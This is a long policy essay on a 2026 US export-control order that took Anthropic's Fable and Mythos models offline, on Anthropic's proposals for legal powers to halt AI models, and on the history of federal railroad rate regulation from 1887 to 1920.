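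The government might get round this in two ways. One is to argue that access to a model can give away the technology inside it, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat handing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The article argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export either.

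The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested the other way in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. This argument does not depend on whether the customer receives the model, but it fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which controlled two whole models rather than particular answers. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and thought the legal basis plausible. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was published, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

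### What a court could have done

Congress has left judges little room to test these arguments. People affected by a federal agency's decision can usually challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act as "arbitrary and capricious". A judge then asks whether the agency had evidence, gave reasons and treated similar cases alike, all of which were in dispute here. But section 4821 of title 50 exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, and from the usual duty to give notice and take comments before making a rule.

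Despite section 4821, a company can still sue on the ground that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. But the second argument is very hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company challenging export restrictions under the same act, because it had not shown that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit on their power. The meaning of "release" in the export regulations is probably not clear enough to meet that test. A challenger might do better by arguing that Lutnick had skipped a procedure that section 4817 requires, if a court agreed that the requirement applied to interim controls.

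While Anthropic negotiated, one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)), a kind of claim that section 4821 does not bar.

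Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left nothing for the judge to vacate. Legion could still have argued that the dispute was live because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but no court appears to have ruled on whether Commerce had the authority it claimed. The department can therefore use the same theory again. Even a successful suit might have come too late to matter much. The June order lasted 18 days, and in the Pentagon case, where the ordinary grounds of review were available, Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after suing.

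### The request and the order compared

The proposal in the table below includes the safeguards that Anthropic offered as options.

| | Anthropic's proposal | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A new statute | Existing export-control law |
| Who is covered | Every developer above the thresholds | Two models from one developer |
| Risks | Four listed risks, including cyberattacks | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
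| Trigger | One of four violations | Officials' own judgement of the risk |
| Evidence | Published reports and a review by an evaluator with no stake in the developer | Amazon's private report and, by Kessler's account, a government evaluation |
| Remedy | Fines, a bar on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model in use | A licence requirement for all foreigners, which led to a worldwide shutdown |
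| Role of courts | The agency must sue, or win a court's approval before a provisional order lapses | No prior approval, and very limited review afterwards |
| Equal treatment | The same standard for equally capable models | No stated standard |
| How it ends | The developer corrects the violation, or a court rules against the agency | The commerce secretary decides |

Under both Anthropic's proposal and the order, the government could take a model out of use because of cyber risk. An agency under Anthropic's framework could also have acted as quickly as Lutnick did on the Friday night if it believed a catastrophe was imminent. But the agency would have had to point to a violation and then persuade a judge, whereas Lutnick could keep his order in force for as long as he liked without explaining it to anyone.

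The proposal would not have prevented the order even if every safeguard had been enacted, because it did not change the Commerce Department's existing power. Officials who found the new procedure too slow or too demanding could have used that power instead.

### Whether Anthropic got what it asked for

Two days after the order, SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argued in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (2026) that the company had nothing to complain about. Gyges went through Amodei's request phrase by phrase. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model, and it had blocked one. He wanted a third party to assess the risk, and Amazon, a contractor that the government trusts with sensitive work, had done so. Cybersecurity was one of the four risks he listed. As for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, Gyges replied that the courts already provided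 it and that Amodei had had years to ask for anything more.

Amodei had asked for more, since the framework Anthropic published with his essay set out court enforcement, limits on discretion, equal treatment and expedited review. If the existing courts were enough, as Gyges's reading implies, Amodei would have had no reason to insist on protective measures. Section 4821 had also closed the usual route to those courts for this kind of order, so the protection Gyges relied on was much weaker than it is for most government decisions.

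Amazon would not qualify as a third-party assessor either. Anthropic's framework would exclude an evaluator with a financial interest in the developer, and Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. That interest should have made Amazon lenient, if anything, so its report deserved attention. But its researchers had tested one way past the safeguards, while an evaluator under the framework would have assessed the overall risk with access to the company's internal evidence.

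Rozenshtein's article does not mention Gyges but works as a reply. He thinks Amodei presumably was not asking for a letter without standards, based on disputed facts and personal conflicts, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. He argues that Congress has to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Thezvi makes the same point more rudely, comparing Anthropic's critics to people who tell a man he can't object to arson because he once complained that his house was cold.

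Gyges has a better argument that these replies do not answer. Anthropic had pressed for more government power over AI for years, and it did not change its position when a government that disliked the company took office. Gyges calls this irresponsible and suspects that Anthropic imagined the rules would apply to others, such as academics and open-source projects. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with thresholds that exempt small developers and cover Anthropic. But the warning about who will hold the power stands whether or not the request matched the order, because the conditions in Amodei's essay did not bind the officials who acted on 12 June.

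The request plays almost no part in Ball's explanation of the order. He compares the episode to a country with no drug regulator, only a voluntary scheme for showing new drugs to officials. A company that has long warned about the dangers of its own drug sells it without using the scheme. A few patients are hospitalized, the company explains that the benefits still outweigh the risks, and a government that no longer trusts the company bans the drug. Ball thinks something similar happened in June, when White House officials with little technical background and a low opinion of Anthropic had to judge a technical question quickly. He also blames Anthropic, which he considers naive for releasing Fable without explicit approval when so many officials saw the company as a political enemy.

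On this account, the order was mostly an incompetent use of an existing power, made worse by hostility. Some evidence suggests that hostility was a motive in its own right. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and Amazon's warning was real. Lutnick also restored both models within three weeks, and a campaign to ruin the company would probably have lasted longer.

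Ball and Rozenshtein both conclude that the United States needs a law that restrains officials as well as companies. Ball points out that when the Food and Drug Administration rejects a drug, it has to give written reasons that fall within its statute, and the company can appeal. Such a law would help only if officials followed it. The Pentagon had a statute with required steps in February, and a judge found that Hegseth had skipped several.

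### Cause, legitimacy and justification

People who say that Anthropic brought the order on itself may mean that its request caused the order, that the request made the order look legitimate, or that its public warnings about its models gave officials their justification. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

Very little evidence supports the claim that the request caused the order. The order came two days after the request, but it also came three days after Fable's release and one day after Amazon's call, and officials named the bypass as their reason. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the administration had already considered export controls in the preceding weeks, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. It held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. Lutnick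 used a 2018 law, so he did not need the new power Anthropic had requested. Officials would probably have issued the same order even if Amodei had never published his essay.

The request helped some people defend the order, or at least take satisfaction in it. Sacks reminded his readers that Anthropic had "asked for government regulation of Mythos", and thezvi found "he asked for this" comments everywhere. But the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who complained that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", called the order "truly outrageous". Anthropic could also use the request in its own defence. It told the public that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Rozenshtein quoted Amodei's conditions for the same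 purpose. A company that opposed all regulation could not have made that argument, though it might not have needed to. None of this shows that the request changed an official's decision or the length of the shutdown.

The claim about the warnings is much better supported. Sacks cited Anthropic's own promotion of Mythos and accused the company of playing down the bypass in a way that did not suit "the AI safety company". Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that White House officials had taken Anthropic's repeated warnings about Mythos seriously and had designed part of the June executive order around them. Even if the bypass of Fable's safeguards was minor, those warnings made it awkward for Anthropic to argue that on 12 June.

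Silence would not necessarily have protected Anthropic. Government agencies had tested Fable and begun to use Mythos, so they could learn what the models could do without reading the company's announcements. Sacks had not always believed Anthropic's warnings. Ball recalls that in the weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview, Sacks suggested that it had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Sacks later argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. By June he was citing Anthropic's warnings as grounds for action against Anthropic alone.

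Other developers may still decide that being candid with the government is dangerous. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Thezvi noted that the order gave companies a reason to play down or hide what a new model can do. Either response would deprive officials of the information they need to use a halt power well. The agency described in Anthropic's own framework would need that information too, since it would act largely on what developers and their evaluators report.

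## How Anthropic tried to narrow halt powers in bills of 2024 and 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a stronger government power than any in Anthropic's June framework. He said he would set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, and that the agency should be able to take the licence away. But OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing powerful models. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint as proposing a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

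In 2024, Anthropic objected to letting California officials act against a developer before a model had done any harm. By June 2026, it was asking for a federal power to do that. But it tried to keep the power narrow in the wording it proposed for both California's SB 1047 and a 2026 federal bill.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

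A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received developers' yearly certifications, issued safety guidance, and later adjusted the computing threshold. If a developer violated its duties, the state attorney general could have sued for penalties or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), even if nobody had been hurt.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. The company wanted to abolish the new division and remove most enforcement before harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, and that developers needed room to experiment. It said a state agency might well choose the wrong precautions, and companies would then spend their effort on rules that made nobody safer. The company also disliked how much the bill left to interpretation, and thought the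 law's effects would be more predictable without a division issuing guidance.

Anthropic preferred to rely on deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, did not follow its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Deterrence is weaker when a disaster is so large that the company that caused it cannot pay for the damage. The exception for imminent catastrophes partly addressed this weakness, and Anthropic used the same idea again in 2026.

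Amodei described these negotiations in a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He recalls spending many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill and drafted most of the letter proposing amendments. He also read public-choice economics to test the warnings about regulatory capture, and concluded that capture was real in some industries but that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made almost no sense.

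Amodei had concluded early on that Governor Gavin Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. All of them detested it, and he hoped a narrower version would soften their opposition.

Wiener accepted many of the changes in August. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges for false certifications. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. He also phoned the governor. The other companies still thought the bill too strict, and OpenAI came out against it the same day as Amodei's letter.

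Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, though he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. None of Anthropic's amendments addressed these objections. The narrower bill still failed, although Amodei may be right that the original never had a chance.

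Amodei was also surprised by how much safety advocates criticized him. He thinks many of them misunderstood the bill's prospects, and that by pushing too strong a bill in too partisan a way, they helped create the coalition against AI regulation that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. This is his impression, and he took part in the negotiations and has a reputation to defend. The companies opposed even the softened bill, so they might have formed the same coalition whatever the advocates did.

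In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it as "a solid path" towards thoughtful governance. Amodei says the company had earlier written a stronger draft, but the bill's sponsor had to compromise to persuade at least one other large developer to become neutral. Anthropic then promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes it played a key part in passing a strict law in Illinois. He thinks this campaigning caused some of the federal government's hostility towards the company.

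### The draft federal bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told Politico the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The framework had offered legislators a range of options, and the draft included a cautious one for the power to halt a model.

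Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework, could not justify a block by itself.

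Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the developers' models and practices. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Commerce could not act on that report directly. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026) gives these details in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. TechSpot adds that no other federal department, agency or office could suspend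 a model's development, release or internal use.

The draft also displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the June framework, in which Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour.

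### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two published in June with four other House members. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June version would preempt state AI laws for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support the bill.

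The table compares Anthropic's October draft with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, or with the June version where noted. Details of the June version come from DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves | Evaluators must meet federal requirements |
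| How often | Periodically | June version: twice a year, and whenever the director of Commerce's AI centre asks |
| Imminent danger | The evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours | June version: the auditor must refer the matter to the attorney general |
| Enforcement | Commerce must persuade a federal judge to block the model | June version: federal or, in some cases, state attorneys general sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day |
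| State laws on frontier AI | Displaced | Displaced |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Not specifically removed |
| Updating the rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model | June version: developers' duties lapse after three years, so Congress must return to them |

Hashim thinks the October draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by including good provisions on developers' own security and by addressing automated research and models that escape containment. But he considers it much weaker on evaluators and on blocking a model.

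Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about such evaluator shopping in June. The draft may have left out standards for evaluators so that officials could not delay a model by faulting its evaluator. Denying Commerce that power protects developers from hostile officials, but it also prevents competent officials from rejecting careless evaluators.

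### Whether a dangerous model would be harder to stop

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the most serious charge when he argued that the bill "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block or restrict a frontier model. If he is right, a company that had asked for a halt power drafted a bill that weakened existing powers.

Calvin is right about the states, because a state legislature can now pass a law that lets officials or judges suspend a model over catastrophic risk, and the draft would have prevented this. The immediate loss would have been modest, since the California and New York laws on frontier models don't let regulators halt a release. But Hashim believed stronger state laws were imminent. If Congress took away the states' power and Commerce could not update the federal rules, only another act of Congress could strengthen those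 rules.

The draft would have created the first federal statute written to block dangerous AI models inside the United States. But the government had already shown in June that it could take a model offline without one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration had "effectively forced major AI models to shut down without any public explanation". On a plain reading, the draft's ban on suspension by any other agency or office would rule out another such order.

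Anthropic denied this. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the new power would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". His claim might be consistent with the ban, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had only required a licence to supply Fable and Mythos to foreigners and had not formally suspended them. Anthropic responded by shutting them down worldwide. A judge could rule either that a licence requirement is not a suspension or that it is one in practice. The federal government would lose little and gain a new procedure if it could still use export controls this way, but otherwise it would lose its fastest way to halt a model.

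The new procedure would also be difficult to use. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The work might take months, and officials might not know of anyone attempting it. They could show that the model was dangerous but struggle to show that more than 50 deaths were imminent. By the time they could, someone might already have made the pathogen. The imminence requirement works better for a cyberattack under way or a model that has just escaped.

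Calvin also complained that the draft told the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A judge would hardly ignore the harm of leaving it in use, since Commerce could not bring a case without proving a risk of catastrophe. But a developer's lawyers would argue that Congress had listed only the harm of blocking because it wanted judges to be reluctant to issue orders. Telling judges to consider both harms would not have hurt a legitimate developer.

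### Anthropic's reply

Cimino replied to the critics within days that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework in the form of a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length and disputes it. Mowshowitz, a blogger, had defended Anthropic under the name thezvi against the charge that it had asked for the June order.

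He conceded most on preemption, saying Anthropic would revise the wording to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended including some preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. The FRONTIER Act had won its Republican sponsor on similar terms. Cimino took the damage and casualty thresholds from California law but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

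Cimino was less willing to compromise on the power to block a model. He wrote that this power was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, though he accepted that too demanding a standard would prevent its use in a real emergency. He wanted courts to act as quickly as they do in emergencies involving workplace safety or dangerous chemicals.

Mowshowitz thought this was a poor comparison, because a workplace accident is limited in size and a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He added that the workplace law is stricter than Cimino implied. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labour secretary can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without first telling the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days, so the employer soon gets a hearing.

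Mowshowitz wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He pointed out that they already do this, as Fable showed, but in a haphazard way that had damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A formal order that the developer could quickly challenge would be better. Anthropic's own framework had offered legislators a provisional order, which is close to this, but the October draft instead required Commerce to go to court first. Restoring the provisional order would address much of the complaint about speed and still leave the final decision to a judge, though a hostile official could use even a few days to ruin a product launch.

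Amodei returned to the subject in his December post, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes by Anthropic, which had packaged the text to look like a complete bill and had made the preemption too broad. He admitted he had never read the draft, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He wrote that for a real attempt he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

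He still favored court review. He thought an agency that can block models as it pleases may become lax about what it approves, because it never has to follow a disciplined procedure. Having to justify its decisions to a judge tends to make an agency more rigorous, so a law that sounds permissive may turn out to be strict.

Amodei gave no example, and the argument covers only part of the problem. The June order does suggest that officials who don't have to explain their decisions may act on thin evidence. But those officials were not lax, since they took down two models within a day of Amazon's call. An agency that has to convince a judge will probably prepare better cases, but it may also bring fewer and leave some dangerous models unchallenged, particularly if it has a small staff and the developer has excellent lawyers.

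### Where the bills stand

SB 1047 ended with the veto. By early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's draft remained a discussion text. Amodei was not sure the company would write another, and thought it might be better to give legislators a looser set of ideas for their own bills.

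He said Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of releases when a model is unsafe. Federal rules would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. These proposals go well beyond the October draft, especially in letting states set stricter rules, but they remain promises until Anthropic backs a particular bill.

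### The price of a narrow request

Mowshowitz thought the October draft came from a company "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Hashim also saw a business protecting itself after a capricious administration had singled it out. Cimino's remarks about abuse partly support them. In 2024 Anthropic had mainly worried that officials would choose the wrong safety measures. By October 2026, after the Pentagon's sanctions and the June order, it had reason to worry about officials who meant it harm.

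That fear was reasonable, but a narrow statute does little to relieve it while officials can use export controls instead. Congress would have to prevent that by forbidding other agencies from halting models, which might leave the government unable to stop a dangerous one in time. Cimino's assurance that export controls would remain in force addresses the safety advocates' concern, but Anthropic could still face another order like the one in June.

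Anthropic's caution has also lost it trust. Calvin wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry", and he and Bullock are among those a safety-focused developer would expect to support it. Narrowing the power also gained Anthropic little goodwill from opponents of regulation. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that Amodei's post drew about 1.9 million views and a wave of anger that a private company's chief executive was designing American law. Some of those critics accused him of trying to suppress open models that compete with Claude. They would presumably have said the same about a broader bill.

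## American railroads and federal rate control, 1887 to 1920

In the late nineteenth century, some American railroad executives wanted federal regulation, hoping it would end price wars and protect them from hostile state governments. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, but the commission had to go to court to enforce its orders. By 1910 Congress had given it the power to set maximum rates and suspend rate increases. Suspending a rate increase is much milder than halting an AI model, but both powers make a company wait for officials before it can act on a decision about its own product.

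### Why some railroads wanted a federal law

Track costs much the same to maintain whether trains run full or empty. When several railroads connected the same two cities, each was tempted to undercut the others as long as the low rate still covered the cost of running the extra train. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes frequent, wide swings in rates on such routes. The railroads formed cartels, called pools, that shared out traffic or revenue, but these only partly worked. Smaller towns often had a single railroad, which could charge a monopoly price. A farmer might pay more to send grain from a town halfway along a line than a merchant paid for the whole journey.

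Large shippers demanded secret rebates from competing railroads. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act* explains that the country had built more railroads than it needed, so these shippers could threaten to take their freight to another line. Many railroads disliked paying rebates but could not safely stop while their rivals continued.

State laws were another problem. In the 1870s farmers in the Granger movement won control of several legislatures in the West and South and began to regulate rates. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1877, but in the *Wabash* case of 1886 it struck down an Illinois law on rates for long and short journeys and left interstate commerce to Congress. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls the state commissions "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt". Railroads also disliked facing different rules in each state on a single journey.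 The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, dates their turn towards federal control to 1877 and gives John A. Wright, a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad, as an early example.

### The limited commission of 1887

John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, wanted Congress to set strict rules that courts would enforce. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois proposed a commission, which the railroads preferred. The final act included a commission but also banned pooling, which the railroads wanted to keep, and generally barred them from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line.

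The act required rates to be "reasonable and just", prohibited rebates and made railroads publish their prices. The commission's five members served staggered terms, which were six years long for everyone after the first appointees. No more than three could belong to one party, and none could own railroad shares. The president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules gave the commission some insulation from politics and from the railroads. If a railroad ignored an order, the commission had to petition a federal court. The judge would presume that the commission's findings of fact were correct, but the railroad could try to disprove them.

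Despite its insulation, the commission's policy changed with its members. According to the Cato Institute (2015), a change of commissioners made it harsher about price discrimination, and under a new chairman, William Morrison, it began to challenge rates systematically. The U.S. Supreme Court stopped this in 1897, when it held that Congress had not given the commission power to prescribe rates, "either maximum or minimum or absolute". The commission also could not set rates indirectly by finding a past rate unreasonable and asking a judge to enforce a lower one in future.

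### The Elkins Act of 1903

With the commission so weak, rebates flourished again. The Pennsylvania Railroad promoted a bill to end them, and other large railroads supported it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*, they supported it because ending rebates would save them money and protect them from the demands of the trusts, the giant industrial combinations of the time. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 250 to 6.

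The law, formally *An Act To further regulate commerce with foreign nations* (1903), made the published rate the only legal one. A railroad that gave a rebate and the shipper that took it could each be fined between $1,000 and $20,000. The act also abolished the prison sentences that Congress had introduced for rate offences in 1889. The railroads still decided what to charge, and the government now punished anyone who paid less. This law came closer than any other railroad law of the period to what the industry had asked for.

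### Control over the rates themselves

The Elkins Act did not help shippers who thought a published rate was too high. William Adamson, a Georgia Democrat, told the House in a speech printed as *Adamson on Freight Rates* (1905) that people had been demanding a new law since the courts "emasculated" part of the old one. President Theodore Roosevelt had already asked Congress to let the commission replace an unreasonable rate after a hearing, in a December 1904 message quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's Second Term*. The new rate would apply immediately and stay in force unless a court reversed it.

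The Hepburn Act of June 1906 gave the commission most of what Roosevelt wanted. After a complaint and a full hearing, the commission could set a maximum rate for up to two years. A railroad had at least 30 days before the order took effect, and then owed $5,000 for each day it knowingly disobeyed. Under the 1887 law the commission had needed a court to enforce its orders, but now a railroad had to go to court to avoid complying. The encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* says that Congress set no standard for a reasonable maximum. The railroads had to rely on an 1898 Supreme Court ruling that entitled them to a fair return on their property.

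The same act restored prison as a penalty, with sentences of up to two years for people convicted of giving or taking rebates. The railroads had operated under the more lenient version for a little over three years.

Until Congress passed *An Act To create a commerce court* (1910), usually called the Mann-Elkins Act, a railroad could raise its rates and wait for someone to complain. The act let the commission suspend an increase before it took effect, even if no one had complained. The suspension could last 120 days and then up to six months more, and the commission had to give its reasons in writing. At the hearing, the railroad had to prove that the higher rate was just and reasonable.

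The act also gave the railroads some protection by creating a specialist court of five judges to hear challenges to the commission's orders. Congress abolished the court in 1913, after its judges had repeatedly ruled against the commission. President William Taft had also wanted to let railroads agree on rates under the commission's supervision, but Democrats and rebel Republicans removed that provision from the bill.

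### The rate cases of 1910 to 1917

Eastern railroads tested the new law at once by seeking rate increases of about 10 percent, mainly to cover higher wages. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, opposed them on behalf of shippers. According to the New York Tribune's *Accelerator of the Railway Economy* (1910), he threw a "bombshell" into the hearings by suggesting that the railroads cut their costs instead. He said that scientific management, a new method of studying and reorganising work, would save them a million dollars a day.

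The commission refused the increase in February 1911. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarises the writer Phillip Longman's view that Brandeis's figure was unfounded, since running a railroad is very different from running a factory. But the railroads had the burden of proving that they needed the money, so Brandeis could succeed by leaving the commissioners unconvinced, without showing that the savings were real.

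In late 1913 the eastern lines again asked for a rate increase, this time of 5 percent. The newspaper report *Railroads Ask for Increase* describes their evidence that expenses were growing faster than earnings and that three years of new investment had earned nothing. The commission's final decision, dated 16 December 1914 in a catalogue entry for the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Five Percent Case* (1914), approved the increase but exempted a good deal of traffic. According to *Eastern Railways Granted Increase*, the railroads had expected about $50 million a year from a full 5 percent increase, and a commission official thought they would now get $30 million at most.

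Congress meanwhile raised the railroads' costs. In 1916, to avert a national strike, it passed a law that made eight hours the standard working day on railroads without cutting pay. Its sponsor was William Adamson, who had complained about the commission's weakness in 1905. Railroads across the country then asked for a general increase of 15 percent. The Morning Oregonian's *General Freight Rate Rise Denied* (1917) reported the commission's answer on 30 June: the railroads were prosperous and their profits were rising. The commission thought the eight-hour day and more expensive fuel had hurt lines in the South and West less than those in the East. It made only a few concessions, such as letting the rate for one class of freight rise from 26.3 to 30 cents per hundred pounds.

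### Federal control and the law of 1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By winter, loaded freight cars were stuck on the lines leading to the Atlantic ports, and President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads on 28 December. He used a clause in a 1916 army funding law and needed none of the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers. The government paid the owners a rent based on their recent earnings. In 1918, because wages and prices had risen, it raised freight rates by about 25 percent, more than the 15 percent increase the commission had refused the companies a year earlier.

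Congress returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920 and changed the commission's task. The encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act* explains that under the Transportation Act, the commission was to set rates high enough to give the railroads a fair return on their investment. The government would take earnings above that level and lend them to struggling lines. The commission soon let eastern railroads raise freight rates by 40 percent and passenger fares by 20 percent, according to *Akron, C. & Y. Ry. Co. v. United States*.

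The new law was friendlier to railroads but gave the commission more power over them than ever. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and a railroad needed its approval to issue shares or abandon a line. Railroads could also form pools, which Congress had banned 33 years earlier, if the commission agreed.

### Whom the regulation served

In *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (2015, first published in 1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads encouraged federal regulation and relied on it to solve their economic problems. His argument anticipated Stigler's theory of capture by several years. Kolko accepted that the railroads did not start the movement and could not have passed a law without support from shippers. But shippers disagreed about what they wanted, and he thought the railroads could always find enough of them to support the version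 the railroads preferred.

The Elkins Act is good evidence for Kolko, who also drew on what railroad men said. In a passage reproduced by the blog neilseconomics (2019), he quotes a railroad leader named Harrison, who declared without regret that "the day of the Manchester school and laissez faire is gone." But such remarks are hard to interpret, because an executive who expects regulation anyway has good reason to praise the mildest form of it. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, reports Bradley and Donway's objection that Kolko took at face value statements that railroad men made under threat of legislation.

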